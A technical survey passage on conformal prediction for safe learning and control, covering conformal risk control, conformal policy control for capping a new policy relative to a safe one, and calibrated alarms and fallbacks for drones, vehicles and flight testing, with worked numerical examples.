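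The researchers simulated a point robot that had to get past an obstacle and a pendulum that had to stay upright. With α = 0.05, they ran ten learning processes of 50 episodes each and recorded the lowest value of h. For the point robot, it averaged 0.021 with a Gaussian process and 0.008 and 0.009 with two faster approximations. For the pendulum, the averages were 0.34, 0.017 and 0.009. All are positive, so the robot stayed in the safe region, but a value of 0.009 puts the point robot less than a hundredth of a unit from an obstacle with a radius of 0.6. Without the conformal threshold, both the planner alone and the planner with an ordinary barrier filter hit the obstacle.

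The paper also bounds how far the learner's total performance falls short of the best policy's. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so with four times as many episodes, the bound on the average shortfall per episode roughly halves. Gaussian processes reached good performance first but became too slow as data accumulated, so the team used the approximations.

According to the safety theorem, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the barrier condition at each step. That would require exchangeable errors, and here too the adaptive update controls only the long-run average. The perfect record in simulation doesn't conflict with this, because the robot can break the barrier condition without having an accident. If h falls from 2 to 0.9 when the limit was 1, the robot has approached the edge too fast but has not crossed it.

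### Which harms a violation rate can cover

The case for model-based methods is that some violations must never happen, and avoiding them in advance requires assumptions about the unknown function. An online update becomes more conservative only after a violation. SafeOpt can rule out a dangerous test before anyone has tried it, and in simulation it had no violations when its assumptions held. If an engineer can defend a Lipschitz constant from the physics of the machine, a method such as LoSBO can give grounds for ruling out individual violations in advance, which a limit on their long-run rate cannot.

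The case for conformal methods is that operators often can't defend an assumption like SafeOpt's bound. If that bound is wrong, SafeOpt neither limits the number of violations nor alerts the operator that its safety guarantee no longer holds. SAFE-BOCP responds to each violation it observes, whatever the cause, and an inspector can check its limit on the violation rate against the record.

A limit of α = 0.05 allows about 50 violations in 1,000 trials, but it does not restrict when or where they occur or how severe they are. All 50 could happen in one week or on one street, and a drone that comes a centimetre too close to a wall counts the same as one that hits it. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

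Fifty failures may be acceptable when each one is minor, the system can recover from it, and the people affected have agreed to the risk or lose little. Disliked films and dropped items on a conveyor belt fit this description, but injuries and crashes that destroy the machine don't. The proofs assume that the system returns to a safe setting after a violation and continues, which a wrecked drone can't do.

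A violation can also be an early warning instead of a harm, such as a drone entering a 2-metre buffer around people. The conformal limit is far more useful in this case, but a claim about injuries also depends on the share of entries that lead to injury, which may be higher when the drone is trying unfamiliar manoeuvres.

The two approaches can work together if the operator gives them different constraints. A drone could use a Lipschitz bound to rule out any test that might bring it within 1 metre of a person, and an online update to limit how often it enters the 2-metre buffer. Errors in the learned model would then cause at most a known number of buffer entries. Protection against a collision would depend on the Lipschitz assumption, which engineers can examine before the first flight.

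## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Records of drone flights under a safe policy contain evidence about bolder policies that no drone has flown, so an operator can use them to learn how bold a policy can be without waiting for violations. Prinster and colleagues do this with a method called conformal policy control. The operator supplies the safe policy, a new policy trained for higher reward and a risk tolerance α, and the method calculates how far the drone may move from the safe policy towards the new one.

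Conformal policy control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. This avoids the bias that arises from estimating the risk of several policies from the records and flying the least cautious one that looks safe. That method is simpler, but it favours policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low, just as picking the route with the smallest threshold did. Conformal policy control builds on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss.

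### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and others, 2022) introduced conformal risk control, a method that limits the average of a bounded loss. The user adjusts a single setting, λ, to make the system more cautious, and the loss must not rise as λ increases. Suppose a drone lists the obstacles in an image, and the loss is the share of real obstacles missing from the list. Raising λ adds objects that the drone is less sure are obstacles, so the loss can only fall or stay the same.

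With n calibration cases and losses between 0 and 1, the method uses the smallest λ for which

(total calibration loss at λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the worst possible loss for the new, unseen case. With α = 0.1 and 99 calibration images, the losses may add up to at most 9, an average of 9.1 per cent. With 19 images, they may add up to at most 1, an average of 5.3 per cent. If a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. With 19 images, it allows one miss, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest error.

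The proof compares this λ with λ*, the setting the operator would choose if the new case's loss were also known. The new case's expected loss at λ* is at most α because the cases are exchangeable. The method gives the new case the largest possible loss, so λ is never lower than λ*. If the loss cannot rise as λ increases, the new case's loss at λ is no higher than at λ*, so its expected loss at λ is also at most α.

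### When more caution can raise the loss

The last step of the proof fails if a more cautious setting can have a higher loss. Suppose a medical chatbot makes three claims with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the most confident one is false. The system removes claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. At a threshold of 0.7 the loss is one third. Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only the false claim, so the loss rises to 1. At 0.95 no claims remain and the loss is 0.

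With such losses, the method can select a setting that passed by luck. Suppose a system has 100 settings, and at each one a case fails with probability 0.3, independently of the other settings. The system also has a more cautious setting at which no case fails. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a setting passes if at most one case fails, and each of the 100 settings has about a 1 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of them passes is about 65 per cent, and when that happens the method selects a setting that passed. The overall risk is therefore 0.65 × 0.3, or about 19 per cent, nearly twice the 10 per cent allowed. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for some losses the risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss.

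The same paper proposes replacing each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. These adjusted losses can't rise as λ increases, so the guarantee holds again, but the method may become far too cautious. Suppose one case has a loss of 0.2 at a bold setting and 0 at a cautious one, and another has the reverse. The average loss is 0.1 at both settings, but the adjusted average at the bold setting is 0.2.

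A less wasteful remedy applies the same idea to the average instead of to each case. The search starts at the safest setting, moves towards the boldest, and stops before the first setting that fails the check, so every setting more cautious than the selected one must also have passed. In the example with 100 settings, the search gets past the safe setting only about 1 per cent of the time, so the risk is about 0.3 per cent. However, the search can't reach a good setting if a bad one comes before it.

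### How much one case can change the setting

The 2022 paper had already described this rule, but proved only that it works as the number of calibration cases grows without limit. Prinster and colleagues derive a guarantee for finite samples. They first show that searching from the safe end is not enough by itself. They construct three cases such that, whichever one is new, the other two lead the search to a setting where the new case has its highest loss, which makes the risk 1.5α.

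This happens because a single case has too much influence on where the search stops. Their theorem therefore adds a term for that influence:

expected loss ≤ α + Kε

K is the most the loss can change per unit of λ, and ε is the average change in the selected λ when one calibration case is swapped for another. If K = 2 and a swap moves λ by 0.005 on average, the risk can exceed α by one percentage point. A user who knows K can lower the target in advance to compensate.

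At about the same time, Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved a related result for any rule that chooses the setting without regard to the order of the data. A rule that would keep the risk at α − b when it sees all the cases keeps it at α in practice, provided that its average loss rises by at most b when it must choose each case's setting without seeing that case. When losses can only fall as λ increases, conformal risk control has b = 0, which gives the original guarantee.

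The size of this excess depends on the loss. Under Angelopoulos's formula, for an arbitrary bounded loss with 101 candidate settings, one of which has zero loss, the risk can exceed α by up to 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 2.5 points with 10,000. The excess shrinks much faster with more cases if the loss changes smoothly and its average crosses α steeply and does not come close to α at any bolder setting. For example, if the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting and its average crosses α with a slope of at least 0.5, 399 cases are enough to reduce the excess to one point.

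Angelopoulos also covers systems that act only when they are confident, such as a drone that asks its operator when it is unsure. The excess then depends on how many places the confidence threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out. If the largest such move averages three places, then with 999 cases and α = 0.1 the excess is about 0.5 percentage points. But the derivation averages over all decisions, including those the drone hands to its operator. If the drone acts alone on half of them, the error rate among its own decisions could exceed α by about one percentage point.

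Prinster and colleagues argue that neither result is more general than the other. Angelopoulos's result allows several parameters at once and many kinds of rule, but it assumes that the parameters change the loss directly, and many safety violations have no such parameter. With a single parameter, his rule selects the boldest value that passes, even if a more cautious value fails, so the safest-first search is always at least as cautious. Prinster and colleagues' proof requires the choice to be stable when one case replaces another, which is generally a weaker requirement than stability when a case is removed. A third paper, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), also bounds the excess risk for finite samples.

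### Capping the new policy

If a drone passes within 2 metres of an obstacle, no threshold in its software can make that flight less of a violation. The operator can only change how often the drone does things that lead to violations. Conformal policy control therefore adjusts the policy:

limited policy(a) = min(new policy(a), β × safe policy(a)) / ψ(β)

Each term is the probability of action a in the current situation. The number β controls the cap on the new policy's probabilities. Dividing by ψ(β), the sum of the capped probabilities, makes them add up to 1.

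Suppose a drone can pass an obstacle at slow, medium or fast speed, and its probability of coming too close is 0, 0.1 or 0.4 respectively. The safe policy chooses these speeds with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the new policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 1, the capped probabilities are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing them by their sum, 0.4, gives the limited policy (0.5, 0.375, 0.125), whose risk is 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.0875.

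| β | Slow | Medium | Fast | True risk | Adjusted risk, 100 flights | Adjusted risk, 400 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0875 | 0.110 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.145 | 0.124 |
| 10 (new policy) | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.230 | 0.300 | 0.249 |

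Many training methods also cap the ratio between a new policy and an old one. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares several of them with conformal policy control. Proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, uses a fixed cap to limit each training update, whereas conformal policy control sets its cap from calibration data to limit the safety loss in deployment.

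### Choosing the cap from safe flights

The operator doesn't know the true risks in the table and has to estimate them from flights made under the safe policy. The method weights each calibration flight by how much more often the limited policy would choose its action than the safe policy did. It then allows for the next flight, whose outcome is unknown, by giving it the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss:

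adjusted risk = (weighted calibration losses + largest weight × B) / (sum of calibration weights + largest weight)

Here B is the maximum loss, which is 1 for a violation. The last two columns of the table assume that the calibration flights match the true probabilities exactly.

Of 100 flights under the safe policy, about 80 are slow, 15 medium and 5 fast, with 3.5 violations on average. At β = 1, a slow flight has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and any other flight has a weight of 2.5. The weights add up to 100 and the weighted violations to 3.5 × 2.5 = 8.75. With the next flight included, the adjusted risk is (8.75 + 2.5)/(100 + 2.5) = 0.110. If α = 0.1, the method rules out β = 1, although the true risk at β = 1 is within the limit.

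With 400 flights, the allowance for the next flight matters less. The adjusted risk is (35 + 2.5)/(400 + 2.5) = 0.093, and the method accepts β = 1, which requires 180 safe flights. More safe data therefore lets the drone explore more, even if all of it comes from the old policy. The safe policy flies at medium or fast speed 20 per cent of the time. If the operator searches all values of β, 100 calibration flights allow a share of 45 per cent and 400 allow 54 per cent. With unlimited data the share would be 57 per cent, at β = 1.33.

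Real records would not match the probabilities exactly. If one more flight at medium or fast speed ended in a violation instead of a safe pass, the adjusted risk at β = 1 would rise by 2.4 percentage points with 100 flights, but by only 0.6 points with 400.

The search goes from low β to high and stops at the first failure, because here too the risk may not rise steadily as β increases. Suppose only medium speed were dangerous, with a violation probability of 0.3. The drone would fly at medium speed 15 per cent of the time under the safe policy, 50 per cent at β = 2 and 30 per cent under the new policy. The risk would rise from 0.045 to 0.15 and then fall to 0.09. With α = 0.1, the search would stop before β = 2 and never reach the new policy, even though its risk is within the limit.

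### What the theorem guarantees

For this method, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in the selected β when a different case is left out of the calibration data. If β typically changes from 1 to 1.01, then with α = 0.1 and B = 1 the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. In the example with 400 flights, a rough calculation puts ε at about 0.02, for a limit of about 0.118. The selected policy has a true risk of about 0.094 there, so the extra term may be pessimistic. An operator could estimate ε by leaving out cases and repeating the search, but an estimate of ε gives only an estimate of the limit.

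This theorem requires only that the policy change smoothly with β, whereas the theorem for general losses requires the loss to change smoothly with the setting, which is an assumption about the environment. The cap ensures that the policy changes smoothly. If β changes by 1 per cent, no action's probability changes by more than about 1 per cent. Between β = 1 and β = 2, for example, the probability of flying fast rises by a third and that of flying slowly falls by a third.

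The safe policy's true risk must be at most α. Any existing policy that meets this condition will do, and a looser α makes it easier to meet. The operator can partly check the condition using the records, since the safe policy itself should pass the adjusted test. This takes at least 14 flights in the example. If the safe policy fails, the method still falls back on it, and the operator is relying only on the assumption that its risk is at most α. The guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets, and it depends on the mix of situations staying the same.

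Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and others introduced in 2019, instead guarantee that any policy they return meets the limit with a high probability, which the user chooses. If the evidence is too weak, they return no policy. Conformal policy control can make another developer's unsafe policy usable by limiting how far it departs from a safe one, which Seldonian algorithms can't do.

### Exact and approximate weights

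The theorem assumes exact weights. In the first round, all calibration flights come from the safe policy, and the ratios in the example are exact. In later rounds, Prinster and colleagues use the mixture shortcut described earlier, so the theorem does not cover the method as they run it.

The allowance for the next case is also approximate when there are too many actions to check, because the method then uses the largest weight among a sample of proposed actions. If the sample misses an action with a larger weight, the allowance is too small. In the first round, an operator could instead use the upper limit that the cap imposes, β/ψ(β), which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 at β = 1. But ψ(β) also has to be estimated by sampling when there are too many actions to list. The experiments are therefore the main evidence that the approximate method controls risk.

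### Drawing actions by rejection sampling

A drone with three speeds can compute the limited policy directly. A model that writes sequences of 32 letters from an alphabet of 32 has about 10⁴⁸ possible actions, so nobody can add up their capped probabilities. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The software draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min(1, β × safe policy(a) / new policy(a))

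If it rejects the action, it draws another. At β = 1, it accepts every slow proposal, half of the medium ones and a tenth of the fast ones, or 40 per cent overall. The accepted actions follow the limited policy exactly. Rejected proposals use computing time but cause no violations, because the drone never carries them out.

The software can also draw an action from the safe policy and accept it with probability min(1, new policy(a) / (β × safe policy(a))). This is more efficient than drawing from the new policy when β is below 1. At β = 0.25, the software accepts every proposal from the safe policy but only a quarter of those from the new one. At β = 2, it accepts 30 per cent from the safe policy and 60 per cent from the new one.

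Both versions require the probability that each policy assigns to a proposed action. Language models can compute this probability for a text, but a planner that outputs only its preferred manoeuvre doesn't provide it. The cap applies only when the system acts, so an operator can change α without retraining either policy.

### Medical answers

Prinster and colleagues first tested the safest-first search without policy control, on nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had answered the questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. As in the chatbot example, the system removed low-confidence claims, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false.

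The researchers tried 20 tolerances from 0.5 to 10 per cent and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The share of false claims never exceeded the tolerance. The search also kept at least as many true claims as two other methods, and often many more. One of these was the wasteful remedy described above, which replaces each answer's loss with its highest loss at any stricter threshold.

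The other method, Learn Then Test, guarantees with high probability that the chosen threshold is safe. This is stronger than a limit on the average, and as expected, the method kept fewer true claims. In this test, a claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo did not label it as supported by the reference answer, so the limit applies to the model's labels, including its mistakes.

### Active learning on three datasets

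The second test combined policy control with active learning. A Gaussian process learned to predict the reach of a robot arm from its joint angles, the noise of an aircraft wing section, or people's use of medical care. It started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and selected ten more, strongly favouring those whose predictions had high variance. Each new record went to training or calibration with equal probability.

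None of the datasets came with a safety constraint, so the researchers created one. They found the main pattern in how the inputs vary together and made records more likely to count as infeasible if they departed from it. The starting records mostly followed the pattern, whereas a learner that selects for high variance tends to choose records that don't. With α = 0.2, conformal policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target on all three datasets while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without any limit.

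The calibration sets were small for this task. With ten records and α = 0.2, even the starting distribution passes the adjusted test only if at most one record is infeasible.

Another simulation compared the method with a standard form of constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which a classifier learns which inputs are allowed. The standard method's violation rate was above 0.4 at all three levels of randomness tested. When the researchers capped it with conformal policy control at α = 0.4, the rate stayed well below the target and the search found values as good or slightly better.

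### Designing sequences

The hardest test used Ehrlich functions, artificial problems that imitate protein design. A sequence scores highly if it contains certain patterns, but it is infeasible if it contains any forbidden pair of neighbouring letters. The safe policy was a small language model trained on sequences from an earlier search. Over 20 rounds, the researchers retrained it to prefer higher-scoring sequences, using a method known to produce many infeasible ones.

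Without a limit, the infeasible share soon passed 80 per cent. With conformal policy control, the operator could set this share through α, and scores still improved over time. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no limit.

### Why a limit sometimes improved learning

In the sequence test, an infeasible proposal uses an evaluation but gives no usable score. If a limit cuts the infeasible share of 1,000 proposals from 80 to 60 per cent, it doubles the number of usable scores from 200 to 400. That gain may outweigh the loss of proposals that depart further from the safe policy.

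In the active-learning test, the researchers gave infeasible records noisier labels, so a learner that chose more of them got worse data. The choice of test records may also have contributed. They were a random fifth of each dataset, so a learner that concentrated on unusual inputs may have improved its predictions for inputs that rarely appeared in the test.

These benefits depend on violations producing poor data, which they don't always do in physical exploration. A drone that comes within 2 metres of a wall can record the wind as accurately as one that stays farther away, and the flight may show where the drone's model is wrong. Limiting such flights then means collecting less information. A crash, however, can destroy both the drone and the recording.

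### What the tests leave open about physical safety

In these tests, an infeasible choice produced a noisy label or wasted an evaluation, but injured nobody. The constraints were also artificial. In the active-learning test, the chance of a violation varied smoothly with a pattern in the inputs, and the researchers made the share of infeasible records depend on α. A drone may instead fail abruptly, for example when a gust is too strong for its motors to correct.

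The tolerances of 0.2, 0.4 and above 0.6 are far too loose when violations could cause serious harm. They also make calibration easier, because violations are common enough to appear in small samples. With α = 0.001, the drone in the example would need about 2,500 safe flights without a violation before the method accepted β = 1.

The method also can't introduce an action that the safe policy never takes. The cap multiplies the safe policy's probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero for every β. This hardly restricts a language model, which gives almost every text some small probability, but a cautious drone may never fly fast. Its operator would first have to add some fast flights to the safe policy. If 1 per cent of flights were fast, each with the example's violation probability of 0.4, they would add 0.004 to the policy's risk, and the operator would get only about four fast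 flights in 400.

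## Warning systems and fallbacks that interrupt data collection

A warning system lets a drone fly and collect data as planned until a model predicts danger, and then a fallback such as landing takes over. A cap on a policy instead limits how often the drone tries something dangerous. The warning system is safe only if it rarely misses a dangerous flight and the fallback works when triggered.

### Calibrating an alarm on unsafe cases

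In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues set out the idea behind most of these alarms. A simulator predicts what would happen over the next few seconds if nobody intervened, and a score rates the safety of the predicted outcome. They set the alarm threshold using only cases that turned out to be unsafe. An ordinary conformal guarantee averages over all flights, so if 1 per cent of flights are dangerous, an alarm could miss every one of them and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Calibrating on unsafe cases limits the share of dangerous flights that get no alarm to a chosen level ε.

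Suppose a flight is unsafe if it passes within 2 metres of an obstacle, and the score is the clearance that the simulator predicts. The engineers have 19 unsafe flights and set ε = 0.1. They sort the 19 predicted clearances and take the 18th smallest, say 3.1 metres. The alarm sounds whenever the predicted clearance is 3.1 metres or less. It catches a new unsafe flight with at least 90 per cent probability, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction.

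The usual minimum of 99 calibration cases for a limit of one in a hundred still applies, but here every case must be an unsafe flight. The bound proved by Luo and colleagues is slightly looser, so it requires more than 99. With too few examples, the alarm can meet its limit only by sounding nearly all the time. If it uses only the ranking of the scores, it must sound on at least 1 − (n+1)ε of safe flights, where n is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the limit. With 50 examples and ε = 0.001, that is about 95 per cent.

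The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets, so a particular alarm's miss rate may exceed it. To be 95 per cent confident that one alarm misses at most 1 per cent of unsafe flights, an operator would have to test it on 299 further unsafe flights and find that it catches them all.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two collections of recorded drives, using an existing model to predict where other vehicles would go. They calibrated it on 50 to 70 unsafe cases in one collection and about 50 in the other. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the proven limit. In the first collection, the alarm sounded in well under 1 per cent of safe situations.

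Single splits were less reliable. At ε = 0.06, the miss rate in the second collection had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target, although the paper calls the corresponding variance of 0.0014 very low. Part of the variation comes from small test sets, but an operator who calibrates once on 50 cases can still expect the true miss rate to be a few points from the target.

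In the second test, a robot arm picked up simulated objects and the score was the predicted chance of success. At ε = 0.05, the alarm missed 5 per cent of failed grasps and sounded on 11 per cent of successful ones. At ε = 0.1, it missed 10 per cent of failures and sounded on 4 per cent of successes. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the alarm sounded on 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps.

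### Where the unsafe examples come from

Before using such an alarm to explore safely, an operator needs a record of unsafe flights. Past incidents are the most realistic source, but they are rare. If one flight in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting 99 examples takes about 99,000 flights. Near misses are more common, and if one flight in 50 passes within 2 metres of an obstacle, about 5,000 flights provide 99 examples, although the alarm then predicts near misses instead of collisions. Old incidents may also come from a policy the operator no longer uses or a city where it no longer flies.

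Engineers can simulate as many failures as they want without damaging anything. They can focus on dangerous conditions, because safe cases play no part in setting the threshold. But the simulated failures must resemble the unsafe cases the drone will meet. If they are all collisions with buildings, the alarm may miss power lines. A simulator also leaves out any failure that its makers did not think of.

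People can also supply examples by watching real or simulated runs and stopping those that look dangerous. The run doesn't have to end in a crash, and the person can object to behaviour that no written rule forbids. An alarm built from these examples reflects how cautious that person is.

### Learning from people who stop a run

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a drone alarm from human feedback. They recorded the drone's state (position, angles and velocity) at the moment a person stopped each unsafe run. In later flights, the alarm sounds when the drone's state comes within a distance r of any recorded state.

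To set r, they measure the distance from each unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others and apply the usual conformal rule to these distances. With 19 states and ε = 0.1, r is again the 18th smallest distance. The same states therefore both define and calibrate the dangerous region. An exact conformal calculation would add the new state to the set before measuring the distances, which could only shorten them. Leaving the new state out can therefore only make r larger and the alarm more cautious.

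Not having to hold out data is valuable when unsafe examples are few. In one simulation with 25 unsafe runs, a random forest (a standard classifier) needed 10 of them for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9 per cent. The nearest-neighbour alarm, which held out none, could guarantee 1/26, about 4 per cent. The alarm separated safe from unsafe flights about as well as the best random forest and better than the other classifiers. For this test the researchers subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the score, which reduced false alarms.

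The guarantee covers whole flights, because every unsafe flight has a first unsafe state and the alarm detects that state with probability at least 1−ε. However, the alarm may not sound until that state, when it is too late to act. The person can allow for this by stopping runs early, or the engineers can record the state from a few steps before the failure.

Feldman and colleagues then used the alarm to change how a simulated drone flew. Its planner had no information about the obstacles in the room. The table gives the share of 50 flights that ended in a collision, with 25 unsafe examples and ε = 0.1.

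| Method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 52% |
| Planner switches to a learned policy that minimises predicted risk | 50% |
| Planner pays a penalty for entering the suspected region | 30% |
| Planner must avoid the suspected region | 32% |
| Original planner, with a backup when its planned path enters the region | 14% |

The backup steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight. This worked better than avoiding the region from the start, because avoidance changed where the drone flew. That moved collisions to the corners of the obstacles, where the alarm had few examples. If the planner stays the same until the alarm sounds, its errors still resemble those in the calibration data. If the backup had never failed, about 5 per cent of flights (0.1 × 52 per cent) would have ended in a collision. The rate in a larger comparison was close to this.

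For a test on a real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights through a model of the test room and stopped 52, for reasons such as the drone flying through a ladder or too close over a table. The team then made 30 real flights, five on each of six routes. The drone avoided some of the behaviour the researcher had objected to, although its warning level occasionally exceeded the threshold. The team had chosen ε to reduce the rate of unsafe flights to about 5 per cent, but 30 flights are too few to check this. Even if none had been unsafe, the true rate could have been over 9 per cent.

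The alarm's reliability depends heavily on whether its calibration data include each kind of failure. In another simulation, the drone could hit pillars in either half of a room. An alarm calibrated only on collisions in one half missed a growing share of dangerous flights as more flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration flights started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near its 5 per cent target whatever the mix of flights. Having a few examples of every kind of failure therefore seems to matter more than getting their proportions right.

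### Aborting a test flight

In flight testing, a pilot performs aggressive and possibly dangerous manoeuvres to collect data on how an aircraft responds, which nobody knows exactly beforehand. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm that signals when the pilot should abort.

The researchers simulated an aircraft with randomly varied parameters. The pilot applied the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, and a run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A linear model used the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the researchers applied the nearest-neighbour alarm to this prediction. They calibrated the alarm on 50 unsafe runs, using the readings from a quarter of a second before each violation. The guarantee therefore applies to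 alarms raised in time, and the lowest miss rate it can guarantee with 50 runs is 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

The team repeated the calibration with ten datasets and tested the alarm on 500 runs. The alarm's average miss rate stayed below ε. The paper plots this rate and the false-alarm rate but doesn't list the values. Without the prediction step, the alarm sounded more often on safe runs. One simpler alarm did better by checking the predicted sideways acceleration directly. Engineers can use that check only when they can state the safety limit in advance and compute it during the flight.

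The study is a proof of concept with no real flights, and the simulated pilot never reacts to the alarm. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to respond to the simplest signal, so in practice the pilot would need an earlier warning or an automatic abort. An abort also ends the measurement, so nobody sees how the aircraft would have responded next.

### Outcomes that the fallback hides

Suppose an alarm sounds on 100 of a drone's 1,000 flights and the drone lands safely each time. Without the alarm, 10 of these flights would have passed too close to an obstacle and 90 would have been fine. The records contain 100 safe landings, so nobody can tell from them that nine alarms in ten were false.

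The original calibration is still valid because it used uninterrupted flights. Problems arise when engineers update the alarm using later flights. If they leave out the interrupted flights, the only new unsafe examples are the ones the alarm missed, all with a predicted clearance above 3.1 metres. Recalibrating on these alone would raise the threshold and cause more false alarms. If they count every interrupted flight as unsafe, each false alarm adds another unsafe state to the nearest-neighbour method, and the region flagged as unsafe can grow. If they count these flights as safe because they ended well, the alarm becomes less sensitive in the situations where the fallback prevented accidents.

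Leaving the alarm unchanged doesn't help either, because the drone never collects data beyond the point where it lands. Its model can't improve there, so the same false alarms continue. In Bayesian optimisation, a safe test near the edge of the safe set enlarges the set. A drone that lands before reaching the edge never runs that test, so its operating region stops growing.

When a person defines what is unsafe, stopping a run early does not make the label wrong, because the alarm is meant to reproduce that person's judgement. But stopping early does prevent anyone from finding out whether the person was too cautious.

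### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Engineers can replay an interrupted flight in a simulator with the fallback turned off. This is inexpensive and harmless, but if the simulator uses the same model as the alarm, it will only repeat the prediction that set off the alarm. A replay is more informative if it uses a more detailed model than the drone can run in flight. Even that model is likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar places, where it is hardest to tell whether an alarm was false.

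The drone could also ignore some alarms at random where a violation would do little harm. Suppose 100 alarms sound over empty fields and it ignores ten of them at random. If nine of those ten prove false, the operator can estimate that about 90 per cent of the alarms over fields are false, just as labelling a random sample of images gives an estimate for the whole set. The estimate may not apply between buildings, where alarms may be false less often. If one alarm in ten is correct, collecting 99 unsafe examples this way means ignoring about 990 alarms and causing 99 violations. That is acceptable only if a violation is minor, such as entering a wide buffer around a tree.

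Retraining can reduce false alarms by making the predictions more accurate. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts a car's next five states from its last five and computes how much clearance the car will have beyond the required distance. The alarm sounds if this clearance is less than a margin C, which the monitor updates with the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès. In unfamiliar conditions the prediction errors grow, so C grows and the alarm sounds more often. To reduce C, the monitor saves the stretches of driving that it predicted worst, groups similar ones, and trains an extra predictor on each group. It later uses whichever predictor best matches the car's recent movements.

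Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated small car with missing or noisy distance readings, and on a simulated race car that met up to five other vehicles after training with one. They report that the monitor detected a high share of the coming collisions in good time, and that retraining recovered some of the precision lost to the wider margins. However, the guarantee is loose over a single run. With their settings, predictions may fail at up to 41 of 200 steps (20.5 per cent), and a collision takes only a few steps.

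In these tests the alarm did not stop the car, so the monitor recorded every outcome. With a fallback, the car would brake after an alarm and often have more clearance than the monitor had predicted. The update would count this as a correct prediction and lower C, so each successful intervention would make the alarm slightly less cautious. Skipping the update after an alarm would prevent this, but the monitor would then learn nothing from its false alarms. Retraining therefore helps when the outcome is observed, but it does not show what would have happened if the car had not braked.

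*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) avoids the problem for one kind of danger. Its alarm detects when a learned vision system misjudges the state of a drone or aircraft by more than a set amount. During calibration, engineers must know the true state, perhaps from cameras around a test area, and they trigger the fallback only when the actual error exceeds the limit. The drone therefore keeps flying when the learned alarm would have sounded falsely, so the records include both true and false alarms.

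The drone also stays safe during these trials, because the fallback takes over before the vision error can cause an accident. It uses the same planner and fallback in later operation, so if the environment stays the same, its vision errors should resemble those in the calibration data. The paper proves that the drone then meets its safety constraints for a whole flight with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/(n+1), where δ is the alarm setting and n is the number of recorded vision failures. With δ = 0.05 and n = 99, this lower bound is 94 per cent. The approach needs an early fault that someone can check before any harm occurs, so it would not work with collisions as the labels.

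### Certifying a controller before it runs

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use similar tools to decide whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning should run at all in an industrial plant. Such a controller may perform well in simulation but fail under stress such as sensor noise or delays. A conventional controller serves as the fallback.

The method first looks for the boundary between conditions that the new controller can handle and conditions in which it fails. Each simulated run gets a score based on how often the controller breaks the constraints, how bad its worst results are and how long it takes to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A Gaussian process models the score, and the next condition x to simulate is the one with the highest value of

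−|mean(x) − 0.8| + β × standard deviation(x) + γ × w(x)

after rescaling. The first term favours conditions near the boundary and the second favours uncertain ones. The third favours conditions that are common in operation, where w(x) compares their probability with that of a uniform draw. In the published settings, w can reach 5 and γ rises from 0.5 towards 2, so the third term can approach 10, while the second is at most 2. The search may then prefer common conditions to those near the boundary.

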